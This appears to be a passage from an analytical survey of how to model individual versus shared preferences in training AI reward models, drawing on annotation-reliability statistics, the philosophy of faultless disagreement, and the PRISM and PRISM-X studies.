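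Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which people should agree on the better response once they know the context. It contains more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo, paired so that each response is better in one context and worse in another. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A pupil writing for a nutrition class should get the essay on vitamins and history, while a pupil preparing for a business competition should get the one on sales. Without the context, every model they tested was right about half the time. With it, existing models were right 63–81% of the time, and a model they fine-tuned on such data reached 96%. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with the intended answers 95% of the time, whereas annotators typically agree on only about 65% of ordinary comparisons.

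The researchers designed the examples to be easy once the context was known, so the gap between 65% and 95% does not measure how much ordinary disagreement is explained by missing context. Another version of the dataset replaces the scenarios with criteria such as a "formal and professional tone", which are closer to preferences than to circumstances. The scenarios do show that a preference can reverse completely without any difference in taste.

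The same person's circumstances can also change. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users, pairs a situation in which a known preference should guide the answer with one in which it should not. In one example, where only other coffee was available, a model told a user who likes pour-over coffee to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the pairs kept for analysing written answers. A reward model r(x, y, u) need not make this mistake, since the prompt x can describe the situation. But calling it a mistake presupposes a standard for what suits the situation, and the user's general liking for pour-over coffee doesn't supply one.

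### Two dates for Malaysia's independence

Missing context can also affect plain facts. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Malaysia's independence. The right answer is 1957 if the question concerns the Federation of Malaya, which became independent that year, and 1963 if it concerns Malaysia, which Malaya formed that year with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A user in Kuala Lumpur and a user in Sabah could choose different dates without either being wrong. A reward model that kept only the more popular date would score the other date lower.

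However, the same standard of accuracy can apply to both users. The question is ambiguous, but each reading has one correct date, and "1975" would be wrong for both users. An answer that explained both dates would serve them equally well.

Chua and colleagues collected judgments from 20 Malaysian participants on 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt came with three responses from different language models. Three participants judged whether each response was acceptable and gave a short written reason. They could accept all three responses or none. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three judges, so training towards a single winner would discard other acceptable responses.

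The 79% figure comes from 20 people, so it is weak evidence about Malaysia as a whole, and Chua and colleagues don't offer it as a national estimate. The participants' general readiness to accept responses is also enough to produce it, without any clash of cultural perspectives. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%, after reading instructions that there was no single correct answer. If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses accepted by a majority.

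The written reasons are better evidence of such perspectives. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted a response that gave practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult. But both responses could be acceptable under a common standard, just as two essays can both deserve a pass. Chua and colleagues define a valid response as one that is acceptable under a *legitimate* frame, and they stress that an unpopular response may be invalid. They object that a single score doesn't distinguish unpopular but valid responses from invalid ones, which assumes that there is a difference between them.

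### Disagreement without error

Some users will still make opposite choices however fully their circumstances are described. Maya and Tom could have the same job and ask the same question for the same purpose, and still differ over whether the formal or the casual answer is better. Philosophers call a dispute in which nobody is at fault a *faultless disagreement*. In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques report an inference from the debate about such disputes that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it. This inference would support step 4.

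The inference from faultless disagreement to "no objective truths" requires that neither belief be false. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) distinguishes false beliefs from faults of procedure. Hu (2020) argues in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* that at least some faultless disagreements involve a false belief, and that they are faultless because both people followed the rules for forming beliefs responsibly. If that describes Maya and Tom, one of them is wrong about the responses and there is an objective truth after all.

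Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* gives a short proof that two people cannot disagree without one of them being mistaken. Suppose Maya believes that the formal answer is better and Tom believes that it is not. Tom's belief is untrue if the formal answer is better, and Maya's is untrue if it is not. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

Realists accept that one of two opposite labels is wrong whenever the labels express beliefs about which response is better, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel replies that a theory should explain why people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room assume that someone has miscounted, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that anyone is mistaken. Kölbel also finds it puzzling that someone could weigh all the evidence, reason flawlessly and still end up with a false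 belief. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism can accommodate faultless disagreement about matters of taste, so realism remains an option.

Another option is to deny that Maya and Tom disagree. On the descriptive reading, each label means only "I prefer this one", so both are true. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that they would then conflict no more than one person who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". Kölbel adds that people distinguish between preferring Matisse and believing that Matisse is the better painter. After a day of looking at paintings, someone may decide that the belief was false, though it remains true that they had the preference. These are good objections to an account of the word "better", but weaker ones to an account of labels, at least where the developer asked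 people only which response they preferred.

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective and to count a belief as mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. Maya's label and Tom's can then both be correct even though they contradict each other. But a claim about the number of chairs must be true from everyone's perspective or from no one's, so the same theory can cover both matters of taste and matters of fact.

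Even on this view, a label isn't correct merely because a user gave it. In one of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, perhaps only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A user who skims a response and misses the paragraph they would have liked best has also chosen wrongly by their own standard. A relativist who accepts step 3 should therefore take "the user" to mean the user's perspective, which the recorded choices may misrepresent.

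MacFarlane thinks that Kölbel's view still fails to account for the disagreement, because each person can agree that the other's assertion was correct. Replying to critics in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, MacFarlane (2021) makes the accuracy of an assertion depend on the taste of whoever is assessing it. Maya's and Tom's verdicts are then each inaccurate when assessed by the other's taste, though each person can still recognize that the other was entitled to their verdict. There is no neutral position from which to settle the dispute, so a developer who declares one of the labels wrong is judging by a third taste.

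The two kinds of relativism also have different implications for old labels. At age ten, MacFarlane used to say that fish sticks are delicious, but he no longer thinks so. On Kölbel's view, the child's assertion was correct when made and can stand, whereas on MacFarlane's, the adult should retract it. A developer predicting the adult's choices would discount the old label on either view, but the label was inaccurate by the user's present standard only on MacFarlane's view.

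MacFarlane suggests that people argue about what is delicious, instead of merely reporting what they like, because the discomfort of controversy pushes them towards shared tastes. Two users who never see each other's labels don't feel that discomfort. According to *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, the faultless disagreements that relativists describe never rationally require either side to change its mind. If that is right, learning that a thousand other users chose the formal answer would give Tom no reason to think he had chosen badly, though their labels might help a model predict what he will like.

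### Hume's better judges

David Hume thought that other people's verdicts can sometimes correct a person's taste. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, he starts from the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself. He grants that beauty lies in the feelings of the people who perceive it, not in objects. But he says that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In his view, people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit.

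Hume's explanation is that some people judge better than others. Good judges have sound sense and delicate taste, have practised and made comparisons, and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard. This matters for step 4 because "user-independent" can mean independent of any particular user or independent of human responses altogether. Hume's standard is independent only of any particular user, but that is enough for Tom to be wrong about a response he likes.

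Hume also anticipates the point about missing context. He says a critic has to judge a speech from the position of its intended audience, and a work by how well it achieves its purpose. Even then, differences of temperament, age and country remain. Someone's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader loves conciseness and another loves a rich and copious style. Where such differences are blameless on both sides, Hume says, there is no standard to decide between them. Verbosity was likewise a common source of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues categorized.

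Hume's account allows two explanations when two users give opposite labels. One user may have missed a defect that a more practised reader would notice, in which case the labels don't deserve equal weight. Or both may be competent and differ only in temperament, in which case each should get the response they prefer. A user-conditioned reward model can reproduce the labels perfectly in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

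Hume insists that who counts as a good judge is a question of fact. Identifying good judges would be circular if the only sign of one were a liking for good work. Hume answers with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

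## Telling an annotator's taste from an annotator's reliability

Disputes between annotators are rarely settled by decisive evidence, so a developer needs another way to tell a difference in taste from a mistake. Statisticians have modelled such mistakes since the 1970s. Their models have separate parameters for each annotator but one right answer for everybody, so a model can take the annotator as an input and still treat a response's quality as the same for everyone.

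### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records in which several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different answers, and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each doctor a set of error rates, which are the probabilities of that doctor recording each possible answer for each true answer.

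Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each doctor's error rates, because neither is known but each can be estimated from the other. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and counts each doctor's errors against that guess. It then applies Bayes' rule to the error rates to get the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

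Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the error rates overturn a majority vote. Items belong to category 1 or category 2, and 80% belong to category 2. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. When the truth is 1, the first two say so 75% and 65% of the time, and the third wrongly says 2 only 10% of the time. When the truth is 2, the first two wrongly say 1 in 40% and 30% of cases, and the third correctly says 2 in 80%. Multiplying gives

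truth is 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

truth is 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing each number by their sum gives category 2 a probability of 0.89, although two of the three annotators chose category 1.

An annotator whose answers don't depend on the truth has no effect on the result. One who is always wrong on a two-way question is as informative as one who is always right, because the model can reverse the answers. But if too many annotators are usually wrong, the model can't separate truth from error. Swapping the two categories in both the true answers and the error rates leaves the observed labels equally probable, so the model can only choose between the two versions by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

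### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought this idea to the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm, Crowd-BT, builds one ranking from the comparisons of paid online workers, for instance a ranking of texts by reading difficulty. Each annotator k has a parameter η_k, the probability of agreeing with the true preference:

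P(k chooses A) = η_k × sigmoid(q(A) − q(B)) + (1 − η_k) × sigmoid(q(B) − q(A))

Here q is a score shared by all annotators. If η_k is 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If it is 0.5, the annotator's labels are random and don't affect the ranking. If it is 0, the annotator reliably favours the worse item, and Crowd-BT reverses the labels.

A simpler formula, which Liu and colleagues present in their survey of RLHF, multiplies the gap in quality by the annotator's reliability:

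P(h chooses A) = sigmoid(b_h × (q(A) − q(B)))

Suppose A is better than B by 1. An annotator with b = 2 chooses A with probability 0.88, and one with b = 0.5 with probability 0.62. An annotator with b = −1 chooses A with probability 0.27, so they usually choose the worse response.

The two formulas differ most when one response is obviously better. With a gap of 10, an annotator with b = 0.5 chooses the better response more than 99% of the time. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.9 never chooses it more than 90% of the time, however large the gap. The b parameter is therefore better for modeling annotators who struggle with close calls, and η for those who sometimes click without reading.

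In the simpler formula, the score behind annotator h's choices is b_h × q(A). This score varies with the person, as r(A, u) does in a user-conditioned reward model, but q(A) is the same for everyone. If every b is positive, everyone leans towards the same response in every pair, so knowing who the user is never changes which response to give. However, q need not represent quality, since the mathematics would be the same if q measured brevity and b measured how much each person cares about it.

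### One pattern of choices or several

A taste model, such as a reward-feature model, instead gives each person their own weights on several features. Maya's weights were 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, and Tom's were 0.2 and 1.5. The table compares them with three annotators from the reliability model on two pairs of responses. The first is the pair Maya and Tom disagreed about, and in the second, one response has 1 more point of both features. For the three reliability-model annotators, the quality gap is 1 in the first pair and 2 in the second.

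| Annotator | Log odds, first pair | Log odds, second pair | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| b = −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Maya | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tom | −1.1 | 1.7 | −1.5 |

Under the reliability model, each log odds is b times the gap, so every annotator's row is a multiple of the same list of gaps and the table has *rank one*. A taste model allows a rank as high as its number of features. No single reliability can turn Maya's row into Tom's, because he leans toward the opposite response in the first pair and toward the same response, slightly more strongly than she does, in the second. In Crowd-BT, the table of log odds doesn't have rank one, but the table of choice probabilities does if you subtract a half from each probability.

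A rank-one fit does not prove that annotators share a standard of quality. A reliability model would perfectly fit the simulated annotators in Li and colleagues' Reddit experiment, with length as q and a negative b for the three who preferred short summaries. It would also fit the two opposed users in UltraFeedback-P.

A higher rank doesn't prove a difference in taste either. Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. A doctor and a lawyer who each judge well in their own field and poorly in the other's would produce a table of rank two even if every response had one true quality. But as long as both did better than chance, they would both tend to prefer the better response in every pair. Reversals like Tom's are therefore better evidence of taste than rank alone, though a mistaken belief about one topic could also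 produce them.

A negative b is just as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues suggest that such annotators may be malicious or poorly informed, or may have misunderstood the labelling criteria, for example by taking a score of 1 to mean "best" when it meant "worst". Reversing the labels corrects that mistake. But if an annotator simply likes short summaries, reversing the labels would record them as preferring the summaries they rejected.

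### A test for a shared answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed *cultural consensus theory* in *Culture as Consensus*. The method estimates the correct answers and how well each person knows them at the same time. It also includes a check on whether the people share the same set of correct answers.

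The theory assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone in the group, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Person i knows an answer with probability D_i, called competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

P(i and j match) = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L

Suppose three people answer the same true–false questions, and the three pairs agree on 86%, 78% and 81.5% of them. Correcting for guessing gives 0.72, 0.56 and 0.63 as the products of each pair's competences. If nobody's competence is negative, the individual competences must be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, so they can be calculated from agreement alone, without an answer key.

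With more people, there are more products than competences, so the equations can fail to fit, which makes the assumptions testable. If they hold, one factor should account for most of the agreement, and everyone should have a positive value on it. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 general-knowledge questions. They measured how much agreement each factor explained by its eigenvalue, which was 13.95 for the largest factor and 2.71 for the next. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the correct answers.

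Romney and colleagues also reanalysed interviews from Guatemala about 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, one factor explained 69% of the variance and the next explained 8%, so the data passed the test for shared beliefs. On whether a disease needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about this question. That result could come from stable personal views or from guesswork, and the test doesn't distinguish them. The theory excludes "idiosyncratic preferences" by assumption, and its inventors say that preference data need other kinds of model. Later versions, such as the one in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), allow several answer keys in the same data.

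A set of answers can pass the test and still produce a wrong answer key. In the students' quiz, the method recovered every answer but one. Most students thought the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the method marked that as true. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter give an extreme case in which two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a two-way question agree perfectly, even after an adjustment for chance.

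People can also pass because they share a taste. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to survey answers on subjects including happiness and religious values. Some language models scored higher for "competence" in certain subjects than the average human respondent, but Pothugunta and Lalor warn that the higher scores mean only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's. A respondent with unusual religious values would score low without being ignorant.

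Whether annotators answer independently also matters. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports a test on panels of four personas, all played by the same language model, for each of 20 countries. The usual threshold for passing is a first eigenvalue three times the second, and all 20 panels passed, with a median ratio of about 23. Because one model gave all the answers, the personas' agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between four separate people.

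### Treating disagreement as unreliability

Developers still apply Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to chatbot training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduced Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses the method to estimate how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible "latent true preference". They define that preference as the real difference in quality between the responses. They also say it is a statistical way of combining conflicting labels and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation still counts every departure from it as an error.

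RGPO trains on the inferred preferences and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and a scaling coefficient of 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. RGPO drops inferred ties from training. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29% under RGPO.

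RGPO improved most of the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The gains are good evidence that disputed pairs are poor training data for a single model meant for everyone, but weak evidence that the disputes were errors. The benchmarks use an automatic judge that doesn't represent any particular user, so a model that satisfies the most widely shared preferences would do well on them even if every annotator had labelled perfectly.

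Results from a second dataset, HelpSteer2, make it less clear that RGPO was finding reliable people. The dataset doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the first position as one annotator's, those in the second as another's, and so on. RGPO still improved most results. They argue that the positions show systematically different scoring patterns, but a score for a position in a list doesn't measure anyone's judgment.

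The extra ties make personalization harder. If Maya and Tom reliably want different responses, the pairs that show this are the most likely to be down-weighted or dropped, but a user-conditioned reward model would learn the difference from those same pairs.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

When we explain a rating by the annotator's taste or reliability, we assume that the annotator has something definite to report. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to believe that this person's taste in greetings changed so much, or that the greeting had a true quality that was so hard to judge.

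Researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, with no real opinion behind the scores, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, formed on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency and classified them by their content.

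Wording also had a large effect. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

A reliability model can represent some of this with a value of b close to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that extra annotator parameters could fit much of the inconsistency, but object that this would put different problems on a single scale of noise. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, while someone with no opinion has no preference to learn. The inconsistency also doesn't simply average out. In the harm ratings, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points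 lower, so including them makes prompts look safer.

A taste model fitted to ten arbitrary choices will still produce a list of personal weights, and the developer may mistake it for a description of the user.

### Data that would separate the three

Suppose Tom chooses a short, casual answer over a long, formal one. A developer could show him the same pair a few weeks later, with the order reversed and the question slightly reworded. If Tom switches, he may have no settled preference, or he may like the two answers almost equally. Repeating the test with several pairs, including some with large differences, would help distinguish these two explanations, because an annotator with a real preference should waver mainly on the close pairs.

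If Tom repeats the choice, much of the noise is ruled out, but he could still be making a stable mistake. Someone who believes Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose the same wrong answer every time. To catch such mistakes, the developer can mix in pairs for which experts have established the better answer. If an annotator gets these pairs wrong, the developer has reason to discount their labels on similar questions. A good score is weaker evidence of reliability, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items.

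The known answers have to come from outside the crowd of annotators. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts could treat a pair as known if more than 10 annotators have ranked it and at least 90% agree. That is reasonable for reading difficulty, but for tone it would treat a common taste as the correct answer and rate annotators who don't share it as less reliable.

Tom's reasons give the developer information that his choices don't. If he prefers an answer because "it gives the right date," the developer can check that claim. "It gets to the point" suggests a taste, especially if the answer is concise and Tom gives the same reason for other pairs. Reasons can also show that Tom takes "helpful" to mean brief while Maya takes it to mean thorough. Repeated labels would not reveal this, because Tom and Maya could each apply their own meaning consistently.

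Most existing preference datasets can't be used to check whether an annotator is consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same response twice. Where annotator identities are missing, as in HelpSteer2, a developer can't even tell which labels came from the same person.

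## How much of people's preference between responses is personal

Two people may choose differently because they want different things, but the same person doesn't always choose the same way twice. For a user-conditioned reward model, a preference is personal to the extent that people agree with themselves more than with each other. Measuring this requires knowing how often two people agree about a pair of responses and how often one person repeats a choice when asked again. In studies of real users, researchers usually measure the first rate and have to guess the second.

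### The PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded who prefers which response. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The samples from Britain and the United States roughly match those countries' populations, but the participants as a whole are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

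The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, participants could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they raised something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Participants wrote the opening prompt and saw responses from up to four of 21 models. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that one score wouldn't influence the next. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

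PRISM's participants received no instructions on what a good response looks like, so the dataset belongs to the descriptive paradigm of annotation. By design, two thirds of its conversations concern values or controversies, which makes it useful for finding disagreement but poorly suited to estimating how common it is in everyday use.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with little spread. The average rating for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants therefore agreed more about the importance of accuracy than about whether answers should share their outlook. But these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular responses. Two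 people who both want facts can also disagree about which response is factual.

Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two people's ratings may only mean that they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for groups of people who had asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who had asked some version of "Does God exist?" People's preferences still differed within such groups. This is better evidence of personal differences than the raw ratings, though these participants still saw responses from different selections of models.

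Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) write in *PEARL* that the same PRISM response can score 85 on the slider from one user and 40 from another. A generous rater and a severe one could produce those scores while ranking every response in the same order. One person's scores for the same text can also differ by more than 45 points, as they did for the PRISM participant who gave one friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100.

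In PRISM, rankings of the 21 models shifted with the topic and with the participants' region. Zephyr did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the reverse. Mistral's model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a Llama model fell seven places among those in Asia. The topic result is based on a couple of thousand conversations of each type, but the regional results are less reliable because only 118 participants were from Africa and 60 from Asia. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, almost any of the top ten models could rank first.

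Kirk and colleagues also calculated how often the most popular model would win if a participant saw it next to three others picked at random. In the American sample it would win 45% of the time, against 25% by chance. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may well be true, but the 45% doesn't measure how many people have unusual tastes. The model that is best on average will sometimes write the worst of the four responses, and people with identical tastes would then all reject it.

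### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned for an experiment that Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. Each compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The pooled model was the same Llama, trained further on everyone's PRISM choices with direct preference optimization. The individually tuned model was trained on the same data with Li and colleagues' method, which learns an embedding for each user. The fourth model had no extra training, but its instructions described the participant, using either basic demographics or a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.

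Participants wrote one prompt, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. They did this four times, once for each of the three PRISM conversation types and once about their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | What it had about the participant | First choice | Rating compared with base |
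|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | an embedding learned from their choices | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | nothing | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | nothing | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The individually tuned model beat the pooled one by 1.46 points out of 100 (the figures in the table are rounded). The pooled model, which had no information about the individual user, therefore achieved three quarters of the individually tuned model's improvement over the base model. The difference in first choices was borderline statistically significant, and in the rankings after the full conversation, neither model came first clearly more often than the other.

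Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training on people who want contradictory things produced a model that suited nobody. They suggest that most users benefit from a shared structure in people's preferences.

The 1.46-point gain is what one method could extract from about 46 responses that each person had rated two years earlier, not a measure of how much of preference is personal. An average gain that small could also come from a large gain for a few people and none for the rest. The pooled model may also already be partly personal. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style and people who ask for recipes another, a model can learn to match the style to the prompt without knowing who wrote it. The researchers point out that returning participants may have raised the same topics as before, in which case the pooled model would already have adapted to them.

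The experiment also tested tuned language models rather than separate reward models. Direct preference optimization produces no standalone score, and participants judged only the text. A personalized reward model might predict a user's choices much better than a pooled one and still make little difference to what a small language model writes after training.

Participants also chose the response that felt most personalized to them. The four models ranked in the same order as they had for preference, and in 79.4% of trials people chose the response they had also liked best. The pooled model's responses felt more personal than the prompted model's, although only the prompted model had any information about the participants. People seem to call a response personal when they like it, so a user's feeling that a model understands them is weak evidence that it has learned anything about them.

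### What the shared preference was for

Part of the participants' shared preference was for longer answers. The two tuned models' opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably, and the prompted model was no longer significantly behind the base model in choices and rankings. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the base model on every measure, so its embeddings probably captured more than a general preference for length.

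People may have preferred longer answers because those answers contained more useful information, which would support the quality reading. PRISM told its models to keep responses under 50 words, and at that length an extra sentence may well help. But people also favour length for its own sake, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

An automated grader scored the responses for several other traits. Specificity, meaning concrete content instead of platitudes, predicted ratings best. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher. Sycophancy also predicted higher ratings. Most people would consider specificity a merit and sycophancy a fault, but both raise a pooled score because people tend to choose responses that have them. Agreement between users is therefore poor evidence of a common standard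 of quality until someone has checked what they agree on.

### How far people agree with themselves

Participants in PRISM-X both ranked and rated the same four conversations, which shows how consistent their judgments were. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57, where 1 means the orders are identical, 0 is the average for unrelated orders and −1 means one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, this means the two orders agreed on about 78% of the pairs of models.

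These answers came from the same sitting, so they show how far two ways of asking agree, not whether a preference lasts. Evidence over a longer period exists only for stated preferences. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still represented their views. That test is easy to pass, since people tend to endorse their own words. Even so, 47% made changes when invited to.

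Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, each participant's profile and the four transcripts, and asked it to rank the models as that participant would. Its rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity with a correlation of 0.99, but it identified the individual's favourite in only 40.1% of trials. The gap between 40.1% and 68.8% must partly reflect personal preference that the profile didn't reveal, but it also reflects GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order of its input. It ranked the model listed first as the best 33.8% of the time and the model listed last only 15.0% of the time.

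### Room for personalization

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of agreement into the *room for personalization*, the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model and the consistency of each user's own choices. If a pooled model predicts 70% of a user's choices and no model could predict more than 85%, personalization can add at most 15 percentage points. For Maya and Tom, the best pooled guess was right 53% of the time and the best personal guess 78%, so the room was 25 points.

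The upper limit is slightly higher than the rate at which people repeat their choices. Someone who chooses A with probability p makes the same choice on two independent occasions with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For Maya, whose p was 0.82, this is 0.70. But a model that always predicts A for her is right 82% of the time, because it only has to match one of her choices, while her agreement with herself depends on two choices that can each vary. By the same formula, if all pairs were equally hard, the 78% agreement in PRISM-X would be compatible with a model that predicted about 88% of choices correctly.

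Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. The table shows the share of pairs on which any user disagreed with the others, the share on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority, and how often individual users sided with the majority.

| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% dissent | Siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
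| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The share of preference that is personal varies widely between datasets and depends mostly on who built them. P-SOUPS gives its users opposite instructions about expertise, informativeness and style, which guarantees near-total disagreement. The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are also perfectly consistent, so personalization could account for all of their disagreement.

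TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, is the only one of the three datasets with human annotators, and their consistency is unknown. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time for these annotators, so if the limit is 90%, personalization could add at most 3 to 9 points.

The personal share could even be zero. Suppose five annotators with identical tastes judge every pair. In 42% of pairs the two summaries are equally good, and each annotator picks one at random. In the rest, one summary is better, and each annotator picks it 96.5% of the time. These annotators would disagree on 49% of pairs, at least two of the five would dissent on 27%, and each would side with the majority about 85% of the time. These results match every figure in the TL;DR row.

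The invented annotators fit the table, but the real ones may have been different. To find out, we would also need to know how often each real annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. If all five judged every pair, the disagreement rates imply that two annotators picked at random agree about 75% of the time. The invented annotators would also repeat their own choices only 75% of the time, because they would pick at random again on tied pairs. If the real annotators repeated 90% of their choices, much of their disagreement would have to be personal.

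### Rankings from a few dozen votes

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes the strongest claim on the other side. The website Chatbot Arena combines everybody's votes into one ranking of models. For each of the 115 users in one of its datasets who had cast at least 25 votes, the researchers built a separate ranking of up to 20 models from that user's votes. They then calculated the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall one.

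With rankings based on the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. Taken at face value, the result would mean that people's general preferences are almost no help in predicting what a particular person prefers, which is very hard to reconcile with PRISM-X.

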